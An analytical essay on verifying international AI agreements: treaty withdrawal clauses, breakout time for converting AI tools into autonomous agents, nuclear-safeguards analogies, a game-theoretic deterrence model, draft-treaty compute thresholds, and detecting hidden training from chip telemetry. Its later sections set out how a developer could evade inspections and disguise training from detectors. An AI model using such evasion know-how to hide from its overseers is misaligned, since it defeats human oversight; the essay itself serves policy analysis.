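North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It gave notice in March 1993 and suspended the notice in June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced its withdrawal again and claimed that it had only one day left to wait. It tested a nuclear device in 2006. Many other parties do not recognise the withdrawal, and Finke notes that the United States still considers North Korea to be in violation. A future treaty could prevent this by requiring a party that suspends its notice to restart the full notice period.

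Finke suggests that an agreement capping the computing power used in training should let a signatory leave in extraordinary circumstances at four months' notice. That is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements. Finke reasons that if a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to catch up and begins to build a data centre, signatories must be able to leave in time to stay ahead of it. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months.

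By the same reasoning, signatories to a tool-only commitment would want to be able to leave in days, because an outsider that already has the parts could convert that quickly. But a notice period that short would give the other signatories hardly any warning. With four months' notice and a five-day conversion, they would have about 125 days, compared with five if a party cheated by converting without notice. Negotiators would have to choose between protecting signatories against outsiders and protecting them against each other. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

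A longer notice period is possible. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons requires 12 months, and a state involved in an armed conflict remains bound until the conflict ends. However, a departing party can use the notice period to prepare. Finke raises a similar problem with agreements that expire on a fixed date, since developers who expect no renewal can spend the last months preparing. Under a tool-only commitment, they could do much of this preparation lawfully by improving their models and buying more chips.

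Leaving openly suits a party that is already ahead, or one with a good public excuse, because its rivals can do little with the extra months. A party whose rivals could use the time to match it or stop it would have more reason to cheat. A company that has made a voluntary promise may not face this choice, because it can drop the promise on the day it converts unless the promise includes a notice period.

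### What would stay hidden

A developer that could convert in days would have little reason to hide its data centres, its purchases of chips or its training workspaces. It might still hide them if the rules capped their quantity or if it feared an attack. It would also need to keep the conversion itself secret, unless it had given notice and left the agreement. The secrecy might have to last a few days, or several weeks if the first attempts failed.

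The developer would have to keep any plan to convert, and any rehearsal of long, unattended work, secret for as long as it kept the option open, which could be years. Both are easier to hide than an underground enrichment plant, because they need no construction and involve fewer people. But the developer would have to go on trusting everyone who knew about them, including those who had left.

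## How much warning other parties need

A developer that converts its tools in days leaves other parties little time to discover the conversion. How much this matters depends on what they could do once they knew. It would matter little if they could still take away most of the developer's advantage months later, or if they had no useful response even on the first day.

The American strategist Fred Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, raised this problem when governments were discussing a ban on nuclear tests. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960), he argued that the risk of detection deters a country only if it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) recounts the 1961 article in which he examined those consequences. Iklé expected little from world opinion,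 because people forget quickly. He thought economic and political sanctions would worry cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and would be hard to sustain because the injured country often has other policies it doesn't want to put at risk.

Iklé therefore thought that sanctions would probably fail without military measures, which he divided into restorative and punitive ones. A restorative measure puts the injured country back where it would have been without the agreement. A cheater that expects only a restorative measure gains if nobody catches it and loses little if somebody does. Punitive measures go beyond restoring the injured country's position and deter better, but that country must spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race.

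Under a tool-only commitment, a restorative response would be for the other parties to build agents too, while a punitive one might cut off the cheater's chip supply. Either would take time, partly because the accusers would have to convince others first. Iklé wanted evidence that the public would accept as authoritative and impartial. Roberts notes that this became harder as arms control spread to fields such as biology, where civilian industry has latent capabilities and the line between permitted and forbidden work is unclear. AI would present the same difficulty, since a record of a model working for nine hours without human approval could come from a forbidden agent or from an overnight test of a permitted tool.

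### The nuclear inspectors' timetable

Nuclear safeguards aim for "timely detection" of diverted material. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) reports that a group of technical advisers proposed numbers for this in 1977 and that the IAEA accepted them as provisional guidelines.

The numbers are based on what the IAEA calls conversion time, the time a state would need to turn nuclear material into finished metal parts for a bomb. The estimates assume that the state already has the necessary plants, has practised on dummy parts, and has made and tested everything else in the bomb. An agent's conversion time is based on the similar assumption that the developer already has every permitted part.

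In the 2001 edition of its safeguards glossary, the IAEA said that detection should take about as long as conversion, and it gave a target for each kind of material. The 2022 edition keeps the same conversion times.

| Starting material | Conversion time | Detection target (2001) |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unused fuel, chemical compounds or scrap | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
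| The same materials in spent fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20%, or thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The targets apply to states where the agency has not yet concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity. For other states, it may allow itself more time.

Cochran checks the shortest conversion time against the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. He estimates that in July 1945 Los Alamos made the last of the bomb's uranium parts in nine days or less, so 7 to 10 days seems reasonable. He is puzzled that the inspectors' target for the same metal is a month, since a state could finish its parts about three weeks before that deadline. He adds that inspections are less frequent in practice than the targets require.

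Cochran's more serious complaint is that even a month is too short for diplomacy to work. The agency's staff would not have time to report to its board, or the board to the UN Security Council. Recent experience supports him. The board referred Iran to the Security Council about 15 months after inspectors lost track of its enriched uranium, although a second war broke out in between.

The timetable can also be too long for a state with permitted facilities. Cochran argues that a state with a declared reprocessing plant could take small amounts of plutonium from it without the inspectors noticing. Its spent fuel would then belong in the table's second row, with a conversion time of weeks rather than months.

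American law tried to allow time for a response. Under a 1978 act, officials who decide whether another country may reprocess American nuclear fuel must give "foremost consideration" to timely warning, meaning whether the United States would learn of any diversion "well in advance of the time" at which the country could make a bomb. Ten years later, the government proposed to give Japan advance consent to reprocess for 30 years. GAO's *B-230201, Feb 29, 1988* (1988), a legal opinion from Congress's auditors, found that the proposal failed this standard because nobody could say with confidence that conversion times, inspection methods and political relations would keep the warning timely for 30 years. Greenberg (2019), in *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the "Timely Warning" Standard*, describes 1978 to 1996 as a period of "systematic dismantling".

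The auditors' objection would also apply to a long tool-only commitment. A response that was fast enough when the parties signed might be too slow a few years later.

### The price of deterrence

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates how much monitoring an AI agreement needs to provide a given amount of warning. Gan considers two countries that agree to pause frontier AI development when one is six months ahead. Each can keep to the pause or secretly continue, which gives four possible payoffs.

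| Payoff | What happens to the country | Value in Gan's example |
|---|---|---|
| T (breakout) | It advances alone and the other does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| C (cooperation) | Both countries pause | 2.5 |
| R (race) | Both countries advance | 1.0 |
| S (waiting) | It pauses while the other advances | 0.6 |

To get these values, Gan assumes that survival is worth 1 to each country and strategic control is worth 4. The countries share control equally unless one advances alone and takes all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. For example:

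C = 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5

T = 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. So both advance and each gets a payoff of 1.0, although each would get 2.5 if both paused.

Monitoring can change this. Let *m* be the average number of findings a month that monitoring would produce while a country was cheating, and let *w* be the response window in months. The chance of at least one finding within the window is 1 − e^(−mw). After a finding in time, the other country restarts its own programme and the cheater gets R. Otherwise the cheater gets T. Cheating doesn't pay if its average result is no better than cooperation:

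e^(−mw) × T + (1 − e^(−mw)) × R ≤ C

Rearranging this gives the deterrence condition:

m ≥ ξ / w, where ξ = ln[(T − R) / (C − R)]

The Greek letter ξ (xi) stands for the temptation to break out. In the example it is ln(2.2 / 1.5), or 0.383. Under the condition, halving the window doubles the monitoring needed.

Monitoring also has to be worth its cost. Each country pays 27 for each unit of *m*, and cooperation is worth 1.5 more to it than a race, so neither will pay for more than 1.5 / 27 = 0.0556 findings a month, or one for every 18 months of cheating. At that rate, monitoring deters only if the window is at least 0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If the window is shorter, the monitoring needed to deter a breakout would cost more than the agreement is worth.

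Deterrence in this sense is a low standard. Monitoring that only just satisfies the condition has about a 32% chance of catching a cheater in time. When the IAEA checks accounts of nuclear material, it counts a 20% chance of detection as low and 90% as high. A 90% chance would require *m* to be at least 2.30 / *w*. At Gan's ceiling, the window would then have to last more than 41 months. A government worried about being the victim of a breakout might well want the higher standard.

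### Whether the threat to respond is believable

The response in Gan's model is restorative in Iklé's sense, because it returns both countries to the race they would have had without an agreement. It still deters, because a cheater that is caught gets 1.0 instead of the 2.5 it would have had from cooperating. Iklé's pessimism applies to a country that gains little from the agreement. A punitive response would make deterrence easier. If it left the cheater with 0 instead of 1.0, the same reasoning would give a temptation of 0.247 and a critical window of 4.4 months.

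The injured country must also be willing to respond. In the example it is willing, because it gets 1.0 by restarting and only 0.6 by waiting. But with the other values unchanged, it would do better to wait if a race had more than a 53% chance of catastrophe. Gan finds this problem in a scenario based on the work of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. The leading country would therefore rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout. No amount of monitoring deters the follower until about six months into the pause, when safety research has made a race less dangerous.

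This is awkward for a tool-only commitment because the parties that most fear autonomous agents could least believably threaten to build their own. They would need a different response, such as sanctions, and Iklé's doubts about sanctions would then matter a great deal.

### Why the window shrinks

In the main example, the response window is the time the country behind would need to catch up with the paused leader. At the start of the pause this is 12 months, twice its six-month lag, because the country makes much of its progress by learning from the leader's work and has less left to learn from as it gets closer.

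During the pause, neither country trains a more capable model, but both keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that this doubles research capacity every year, so a secret programme that starts later makes the same progress in less time. The window shrinks to 8.6 months after one year of the pause and 5.7 months after two, falling below the critical 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, the two countries would not agree to pay for enough monitoring, although the gap between their AI systems has not changed.

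That date depends heavily on the assumptions. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last until month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement could not start. The agreement would end earlier, in month 10.9, with either a two-month delay in responding or compute that doubled every three months.

The window could shrink faster under a tool-only commitment than under Gan's pause. The pause freezes the capability of AI systems, but a tool-only commitment would let developers keep improving their models unless it also capped capability. A better model may need less training to become an agent, and the resulting agent would be stronger.

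### From a pause to a tool-only promise

Gan does not discuss the conversion of tools into agents. The model can be extended to cover it by defining the window differently:

w = conversion time + time until the agent is decisive − time to respond

The agent is decisive once no response can restore the other parties' position. The time to respond runs from discovery until the response takes effect. The table uses Gan's values for the temptation and the monitoring ceiling, but the formula for *w* and the times in the table do not come from Gan.

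| Conversion time | Time until decisive | Time to respond | Window | Findings needed a month | Within the ceiling of 0.0556? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | None | None | 0.33 months | 1.16 | No |
| 10 days | 9 months | None | 9.33 months | 0.041 | Yes |
| 10 days | 9 months | 3 months | 6.33 months | 0.061 | No |
| 3 months | None | None | 3 months | 0.128 | No |
| 3 months | 9 months | 3 months | 9 months | 0.043 | Yes |

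If a ten-day conversion produces an agent that is immediately decisive, deterrence needs 21 times as much monitoring as the two sides would pay for. That much monitoring may be technically possible, since it means an average of 1.16 findings a month, or one for every 26 days of cheating. The agreement would work if monitoring cost about 1.3 a unit instead of 27, but nobody knows what it would cost for AI.

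If the agent takes nine more months to become decisive, the agreement works even though the conversion is just as fast. Cutting the conversion from ten days to an hour would then raise the monitoring needed by only about 4%. The speed of conversion therefore matters most when the advantage also comes quickly. A slow response can do as much harm as a fast conversion. In this nine-month case, the other parties could take at most about 2.4 months to respond, so a three-month delay would be too long for the agreement to work.

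The nine-month window would also shrink during the pause. In Gan's figures for two countries with equal capability and compute, a window that starts at nine months falls below the critical length after 5.7 months. If conversion took ten days longer, this would happen about a month later.

These numbers illustrate how the three times trade off, but they are no guide to how much monitoring a real treaty would need. The model comes from a preprint by a single author, who used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the code. The deterrence condition is short enough to check by hand, but the inputs are a bigger problem. Gan writes that "no evidence guides" the values of survival and control, and the monitoring cost is also only illustrative. The model assumes every finding is true and public, so nobody loses time investigating false alarms. Its monitoring cost also leaves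 out the secrets inspectors might learn.

Gan's game is also hard to extend to this case because it is about one country overtaking another, which may be worth much more than building a first agent. The game assumes two governments that weigh catastrophe against strategic control, but a company deciding whether to break a promise would have different stakes.

### How soon an agent would be decisive

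Rearranging the earlier formula for the lead from an agent that makes research *s* times as fast shows what the disagreement is about:

time until decisive = decisive lead / (s − 1)

Suppose a seven-month lead is decisive, which is roughly Finke's estimate of the American lead over China. With a ten-day conversion and an immediate response, the window is longer than the critical 6.89 months only if the agent makes research no more than about 2.1 times as fast. If a decisive lead is 12 months, the limit is about 2.8 times. People who expect a first agent to speed up research much more than this have reason to doubt that a tool-only commitment could deter a breakout at Gan's monitoring cost.

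A developer might gain an advantage quickly, partly because better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. Gan's model covers development from an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, research with the same compute is ten times as fast at the end as at the beginning. A developer could also run many copies of its agent from the first day, on chips it had used to serve customers.

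A small lead might be enough, too. If two countries are equally capable, a secret advance immediately puts one ahead. If that country could use its lead at once, for instance to break into its rival's computers and disrupt the response, the window would be close to zero, and no affordable amount of monitoring would deter it.

The same model also gives reasons to expect a slower advantage. At full speed, development takes 18 months, but the first half of the progress takes about 15 of them, so a breakout near the start would gain little for some time. The leader may also recover after being overtaken. In one of Gan's calculations, the follower cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause and overtakes the leader, which restarts only when the pause ends. The leader still reaches the final stage first, in month 39.6, because the follower's own research is only 13% as fast as the leader's at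 the same level of capability. Gan accepts that this breakout would not be decisive if only finishing first mattered.

A sudden advantage is also less likely because permitted coding tools would already be doing some of the research that the agent would do, and because the quickest conversions of tools into agents tend to produce only modestly capable ones.

Forecasts are too uncertain to settle the matter. Gan cites AI Futures Project forecasts for the same stretch of development, with medians of 9 to 18 months. Their 90th percentiles run from 3.6 to 15.5 years, so the forecasters leave a 10% chance that it takes even longer.

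Unless a developer has kept an excellent old agent, a quick advantage is most plausible when its tools are already close to automating research. As tools improve, the time until an agent is decisive could therefore fall from months to weeks during a single agreement, even if no party breaks the rules.

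## Limiting the parts so that conversion takes longer

A party that lacks one part of an agent has to make or acquire that part before it can convert. A commitment could therefore apply before anyone builds an agent, by making it unlawful for any party to hold every part. In the example based on Gan's model, the window must be almost seven months if the agent is decisive as soon as it runs. A strong tool developer might convert in days, so limits on the parts would have to add the remaining time.

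### The plan of 1946

Seven months after the bombing of Hiroshima, five consultants gave the US State Department a plan of this kind, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946). They first considered whether inspectors could enforce a ban that covered only the bomb, and decided that this was hopeless. Peaceful and military work on atomic energy were the same for much of their course, so the only assurance against conversion would be "the pledged word and the good faith of the nation itself". Governments would suspect their neighbours, which would give each a reason to start secret work of its own. Inspection would also need an enormous staff. Guarding one type of enrichment plant would take an estimated 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as accounts.

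The consultants wanted an international authority to do all the dangerous work itself. They called an activity dangerous if, either as it stood or after "subtle alterations", it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing plutonium or uranium-235 in quantity, and making these into a weapon. The authority would therefore control the uranium mines, run the enrichment plants and plutonium reactors, and carry out all research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could do the rest under licence.

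The licensed power reactors would have run on denatured fuel, which contained additives that made it unsuitable for explosives, so making a bomb would have taken longer. A government that seized the fuel from one of these reactors might have needed two or three years to make a small number of bombs from it.

The plan would also have made the warning clearer. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, gives the example of a uranium mine in its chapter on rivalry between nations. If countries may mine uranium for peaceful use, inspectors have to find out what each mine's owner intends. They don't need to do this if only the authority may mine it, because anyone else who opens a mine has already broken the rules.

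The plan had a major drawback: about half of all atomic power would have come from the authority's own reactors. The consultants also warned that the line between safe and dangerous work would move as the technology changed. The Soviet Union blocked a version of the plan, the Baruch Plan, at the United Nations, so nobody has tried it.

The consultants had an advantage that AI negotiators lack, because every route to a bomb needed uranium. They wrote that their problem would have been vastly harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron. Chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium in AI, but scaffolds and many environments are as easy to get as clay. The 1946 definition would also cover much of the tool business, since a small alteration can turn a strong chat model into an agent.

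### Setting the limit in years

A September 2026 proposal to pause all frontier AI, not only agents, borrows its method from the 2015 Iran deal, which aimed to keep Iran a year away from the material for a bomb. Negotiators would first decide how long a skilled, well-funded team should need to get from permitted AI to dangerous AI, then set the limits to match. Dangerous AI here means AI that can improve itself without people or help someone carry out a biological attack.

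Its author wants a breakout time of at least two to three years. Human institutions need about a year to react, and AI progress is hard to predict, so a limit meant to give one year might give only four months. Progress also speeds up as better models help researchers build the next ones. A team that is 80% of the way to dangerous AI would cover the last 20% faster than the previous 20%.

The author believes that the leading developers are only one or two years from AI that fully automates its own improvement. A capability limit set two to three years short of that point would therefore have to be below the best models of 2026. The author's "gut instinct" is to destroy the weights of at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. Permitting fewer chips could partly substitute for a lower capability limit. For example, a pause that permitted GPT-6 might give about the same breakout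 time as one that permitted the weaker Fable 5.0 and twice as many chips. If someone later leaked a more efficient training method, the body in charge could order the strongest permitted model destroyed.

The main difficulty is measurement, because AI has no equivalent of the separative work unit. Experts could disagree by years about a model's breakout time, and each party would have reason to prefer the estimate that let it keep its own models.

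### Thresholds for training, chips and research

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2025), avoids this difficulty by limiting things that inspectors can count. Its draft treaty would have the United States and China lead a halt, possibly lasting decades, to progress towards superintelligence. The treaty measures training in arithmetic operations and chips in Nvidia H100 equivalents.

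| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Any training above 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Post-training above 10^23 operations, including further training of any model older than the treaty | Banned |
| Other training above 10^22 operations | Reported in advance, using approved methods only |
| Training below 10^22 operations | No oversight |
| Clusters of more than 16 H100s | Allowed only in declared, monitored facilities |

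For the third row, the treaty text also requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, although a note in the commentary calls only for a report.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They chose a limit of 10^24 operations because it was slightly less than developers had used for models near the frontier in August 2025. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 that year, so few private owners would be affected. A cluster of that size would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24.

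The draft also restricts research, which Scher and colleagues admit is controversial. Each year, better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given capability to about a third of the previous year's amount. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take 10^22 in just over four years, and its developer could then train it without oversight. Some advances come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, by itself made training about seven times as efficient. The treaty would therefore ban or control research into better general training methods and more efficient chips, but leave research on applications such as medical diagnosis unrestricted.

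Other work supports this part of the draft. Finke accepts that a cap on training computation alone would not pause AI, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models. In Gan's model, slowing the lagging country's research lengthens the time it needs to catch up.

Scher and colleagues also discuss the objection that their plan leaves breakout too easy because the chips would still exist. If governments scrapped the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues keep the chips because running existing AI is valuable and because they expect strong verification and enforcement to stop a breakout. Scher, Abecassis and Barnett republished the proposal in July 2026 in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They still thought it technically sufficient if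 governments adopted it at once, but warned that further progress in AI could weaken it.

### Agent post-training

None of these thresholds depends on whether a model is a tool or an agent, and they would not have banned any of the published conversions of tools into coding agents. The table's figures for Kimi-Dev come from the size of the model and its training data. The other three are upper estimates that assume every chip ran constantly at the rate Scher and colleagues use.

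| Training | Operations | Below 10^22, so no oversight? | Below the 10^23 ban on post-training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Dev, agent fine-tuning | 1.7 × 10^20 | Yes | Yes |
| SERA | Up to 3.4 × 10^21 | Yes | Yes |
| SkyRL-Agent | Up to 1.6 × 10^22 | Possibly | Yes |
| DeepSWE | Up to 3.3 × 10^22 | Possibly | Yes |
| Kimi-Dev, earlier preparation | 6.5 × 10^22 | No | Yes |

The lowest threshold would have to be about 60 times lower to cover Kimi-Dev's fine-tuning. It would then apply to anyone who ran a single H100 continuously for two days, including many students and small companies.

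A tool-only commitment could instead allow training on single answers but forbid training on long tasks in which the model chooses its own steps. A developer building a strong general agent would then have to do most of the reinforcement learning after the breakout began, which would take 9 to 90 days on its own chips by the earlier estimate. The ban would delay a modest coding agent by a few hours. It would also rule out useful products, such as an assistant that traces a fault through several files and shows a person the repair.

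Such a rule might work at large companies, where many people would know about a long training run, but it could not work everywhere. The trajectories that turned Kimi-Dev into an agent are public, and SERA's developers got a large improvement from $75 of training.

### Environments

Environments can take months to engineer, but public collections have largely removed that delay for software work, so limiting environments would add little delay there. A ban on owning them would also stop companies from testing their coding tools.

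A limit could still add months in fields with few public environments, such as running a business or managing a long scientific project. Developers of narrow tools would want some of these environments for testing. As in the 1946 plan, an independent body could own the environments and run the tests. A company would submit its product and receive only a total score, which is enough to compare two versions of a tool but far too little to train an agent on. The company would have to wait for results and trust the body with its product.

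The delay would shrink as AI tools got better at building environments. A developer could also prepare in ways that are hard to forbid, for example by keeping detailed records of how its own staff carry out long projects.

### Retained weights

Deleting the weights of old agents would probably add more time than any other limit on software. Conversion would take weeks or months instead of hours or days, provided the developer also deleted their run records.

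The rule would hurt tools too, because companies often use the same weights for chat products and agents. A milder rule would let developers keep the base model, which has had no post-training, but require them to delete the versions that learned to act. They could then post-train the base model again on single answers. Customers would get somewhat worse tools for a while, and developers would have to pay for the new training.

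Nobody can prove that weights have been deleted, since a copy fits on a few disks. A deletion rule would therefore depend on employees willing to report a hidden copy. It would still be useful, because an illegal copy would itself be evidence of a violation, like the illegal mine in the 1946 plan. Without the rule, a developer could keep its old agent and say that it uses the weights only for chat.

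The draft treaty does not require deletion, because its main aim is to prevent new training. Scher and colleagues write that once merely running a model is dangerous, governments must also control its use, which would be more invasive. In August 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to be a problem. The September proposal takes a different view of the 2026 models.

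### Chips

The limits so far leave work undone until a breakout begins. After that, the party is ignoring the rules, and its speed depends largely on its chips. At the rate that Scher and colleagues assume:

days of training = 7.3 × (operations ÷ 10^22) × (16 ÷ number of H100s)

Suppose a strong agent needs 3 × 10^23 operations of post-training, a tenth of what DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Sixteen chips would take 219 days and a thousand would take three and a half days. With perfect sharing of the work, 100,000 would take less than an hour. Reinforcement learning proceeds in steps that must happen in order, which prevents perfect sharing, but a large cluster would still remove most of the delay that a ban on agent post-training had created.

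To make this training last almost seven months, a commitment would have to limit each party to about 17 H100s. No company could serve a popular chatbot with so few. A cap high enough for large tool businesses would add little time, except for parties that had no large data centre and would have to build one. Building one could take as little as four months, although Finke notes that the fastest planned gigawatt-scale site will take 12.

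Chips are nevertheless the easiest part to control, because nobody can copy them and few companies can make them. Scher and colleagues note that the Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90% of the market for the most advanced processors. Their draft treaty would let governments limit the number of new AI chips each year, so that no party could stockpile them for a later breakout. A country that left the treaty would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters during that time.

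Another option is to restrict the speed of the connections between chips. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections than running a finished model. A data centre with slow cables could serve customers, but its owner would have to replace the cables before using it for large-scale training. This might delay conversion by weeks, with little effect on tool users. It would be less effective against reinforcement learning, where much of the work is running the model to produce attempts. It would not slow a developer that already had an agent's weights.

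How much a shortage of chips would slow a secret project depends on how few chips it has. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. In one branch, a secret project makes slow progress because it has the equivalent of only about 500,000 H100s, a quarter of one per cent of the world's roughly 200 million. A tool company that broke its promise would be in a much better position, since it could use every chip it had bought to serve its customers.

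### Scaffold software

Limiting scaffolds would delay conversion by hours, or perhaps days for a company that wanted a well-tested scaffold. Open-source versions are easy to download, and a competent programmer can write a basic loop from memory. A ban would also stop chatbots from searching the web or reading files.

The draft treaty barely restricts scaffolds. Its definition of frontier methods excludes techniques that don't change a model's parameters, such as better prompting, although its technical staff would watch for techniques that make old models much more capable. A tool-only commitment could reasonably do the same and restrict what people run with a scaffold instead of who owns one.

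### What anyone can download

Open-weight models weaken all these limits, because their developers have published the weights and anyone can download, run and retrain them. A party in a breakout can start from the best model the rules have let it keep or the best open-weight model, whichever is stronger. No rule can make it start from a model weaker than the best open-weight one.

The September proposal puts the best open-weight models only six to eight months behind the best closed ones, so if every closed developer deleted its weights, none would be set back more than that. The author estimates that the leaders are 12 to 24 months from AI that fully automates its own improvement, which would put a party starting from an open model 18 to 32 months away. Deleting weights might therefore fall short of even the lower end of the author's target of 24 to 36 months, and reducing the number of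 chips would have to provide the remaining delay. The calculation is rough because it assumes that a party in a breakout would advance as fast as the whole industry does now. The gap between open and closed models is also an average impression of capability, and it may be larger or smaller for long, unsupervised tasks.

A bigger problem for a tool-only commitment is that many open-weight models are already agents. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, was a capable coding agent before Zhang and colleagues trained it. Anyone with such a model and a free scaffold can complete the conversion in minutes. Open agents can also serve as teacher models, as GLM-4.6 did for SERA. Limits on the parts can therefore delay only agents that are better than the public ones.

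Governments could forbid new open releases, which would stop the capability of openly available models from rising but could not lower it. If they froze closed models and let open developers continue, open models could reach the frontier in about eight months at the present pace. Their progress might then slow, because many open developers train their models on the outputs of closed ones.

Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can prevent people from using already released models. They think governments can prevent large modifications, because those need many chips. This seems right for a big training run, but the table above shows how small a useful modification can be. Under the September proposal, if someone published a model above the permitted level, governments would reduce the number of chips each party may hold, to slow progress from the new starting point.

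### When the promise limits all AI

The limits that delay conversion the most affect far more than agents. Restrictions on chips, the deletion of leading models and a ban on research into better training would also slow AI for medicine, translation and teaching. A tool-only commitment would then become a general limit on AI capability, which its supporters hoped to avoid.

The limits would also block some of their own plans. Building Bengio's Scientist AI at the scale of the leading models would take more than 10^24 operations, so the draft treaty would ban it unless the technical body granted an exception. The body can grant exceptions for activities it considers safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology. But a very intelligent predictor is one of the most useful things a party planning a breakout could own.

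General limits would also be much harder to negotiate. Scher and colleagues say the political will for their treaty does not exist. Finke adds that the parties would have to agree on when to relax the limits, which requires some agreement on why they imposed them. Governments worried about unemployment and governments worried about extinction might give very different answers.

Supporters of such limits reply that a promise without them restrains only the last few days of work. Barnard and colleagues argued the same about a ban on only the bomb, and the published conversions suggest that the argument applies at least to coding agents. If the first agent would be decisive immediately, a narrow promise offers very little protection, and its supporters would have to accept general limits or give up on deterrence.

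If an agent would need many months to become decisive, the case for general limits is weaker, and a narrower set of rules might be enough. Developers would delete the weights and run records of their old agents, stop training general models on long tasks, and keep the connections between their chips slow. Most tool businesses could survive these rules. For agents better than the public ones, the rules might lengthen conversion from days to weeks or a few months, but only if other parties could tell whether developers were following them.

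## Monitoring for the conversion itself

Limits on the parts can slow a conversion, but other parties still have to notice when one begins. They could send inspectors periodically, or leave the parts in place and monitor continuously for a developer assembling them into an agent.

Occasional visits work against slow conversions. If a developer knows the dates, it can begin the day after the inspectors leave. If the visits are random, the chance that at least one falls during the conversion is:

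chance = 1 − e^(−d/v)

Here *d* is the length of the conversion and *v* is the average time between visits. With one visit a month on average, inspectors have an 86% chance of arriving during a two-month conversion, but only a 15% chance during a five-day one. They would have to visit about every two days on average to have a 90% chance of arriving during the five-day conversion, and every 52 minutes to have the same chance during a two-hour fine-tuning run like Kimi-Dev's.

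A late visit may find nothing, since the developer can restore the approval step and keep the new weights on a disk elsewhere. Even a visit that uncovers the violation may not help much. Daley (2026) writes in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach AI negotiators, that a regime provides "information, not a warning" if it finds a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the model.

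### Distinguishability and integration

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that two properties of a technology help determine whether countries can control it by agreement. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a permitted use from a forbidden one. Integration is how far the technology has spread through a country's armed forces and civilian life. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) explain that inspectors need to see more when uses are hard to tell apart, and that when the technology is everywhere, what they see includes more secrets unrelated to the agreement. A missile silo is easy to monitor on both counts. Daley contrasts it with a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons and may stand in a factory full of trade secrets.

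Closing the loop in software is a bad case on both counts. An agent's model takes in and produces text, just as it does for a customer, and can run on the same chips. Widening permissions may be even harder to see, because it can take only one changed line in a settings file.

Post-training is easier to distinguish, because a chip works differently when it is updating a model's weights than when it is only producing answers. But tool developers post-train their models too. An outsider who detected training would still have to determine what kind it was from the training data and rewards, which are among a laboratory's most valuable secrets.

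Katzke and Futerman think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but they are optimistic about controlling a project to build superintelligence, because they expect it to stand out from civilian AI and not yet be part of the economy. Other countries could see its enormous data centres being built. A state could also limit what inspectors learned by keeping the project's chips away from the chips that run its military AI. They add in a footnote that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less of it.

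Conversion from tools already resembles that exception. The developer builds nothing new, because its data centres were built earlier to serve customers, and a modest conversion needs little training. It also cannot easily keep the project separate from the rest of the economy when both use the same chips. So even if the claim is right about projects that begin with construction, it may not apply to a developer that already has everything it needs.

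Katzke and Futerman also argue that verification need not be perfect, because each state would rather cooperate as long as the other does. In their example, cooperation is worth 10 to each state and a race is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that cooperates alone gets nothing. If *p* is the chance that the other state cooperates, cooperating is better when:

10p > 2p + (1 − p), or p > 1/9

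A state would therefore need only modest confidence in the other. But in Gan's example, a successful breakout is worth more than cooperation (3.2 against 2.5), so a state would cheat even if it trusted the other completely. Monitoring therefore has to be better when the parties want the finished agent more than they fear it. Deliberately keeping the option to build one is some evidence that a party wants it.

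### Telling training from inference

Post-training is the conversion most likely to leave a physical trace. Several experiments in 2026 tested whether outsiders could distinguish training from inference (running a finished model).

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used counters that Nvidia chips already report, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. Across 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip, their classifier classified 98.2% of the samples correctly, but it detected only 43% to 87% of new disguises that they designed with knowledge of how it worked. The readings also pass through software that the operator controls, so the method needs hardware that stops the operator from falsifying them.

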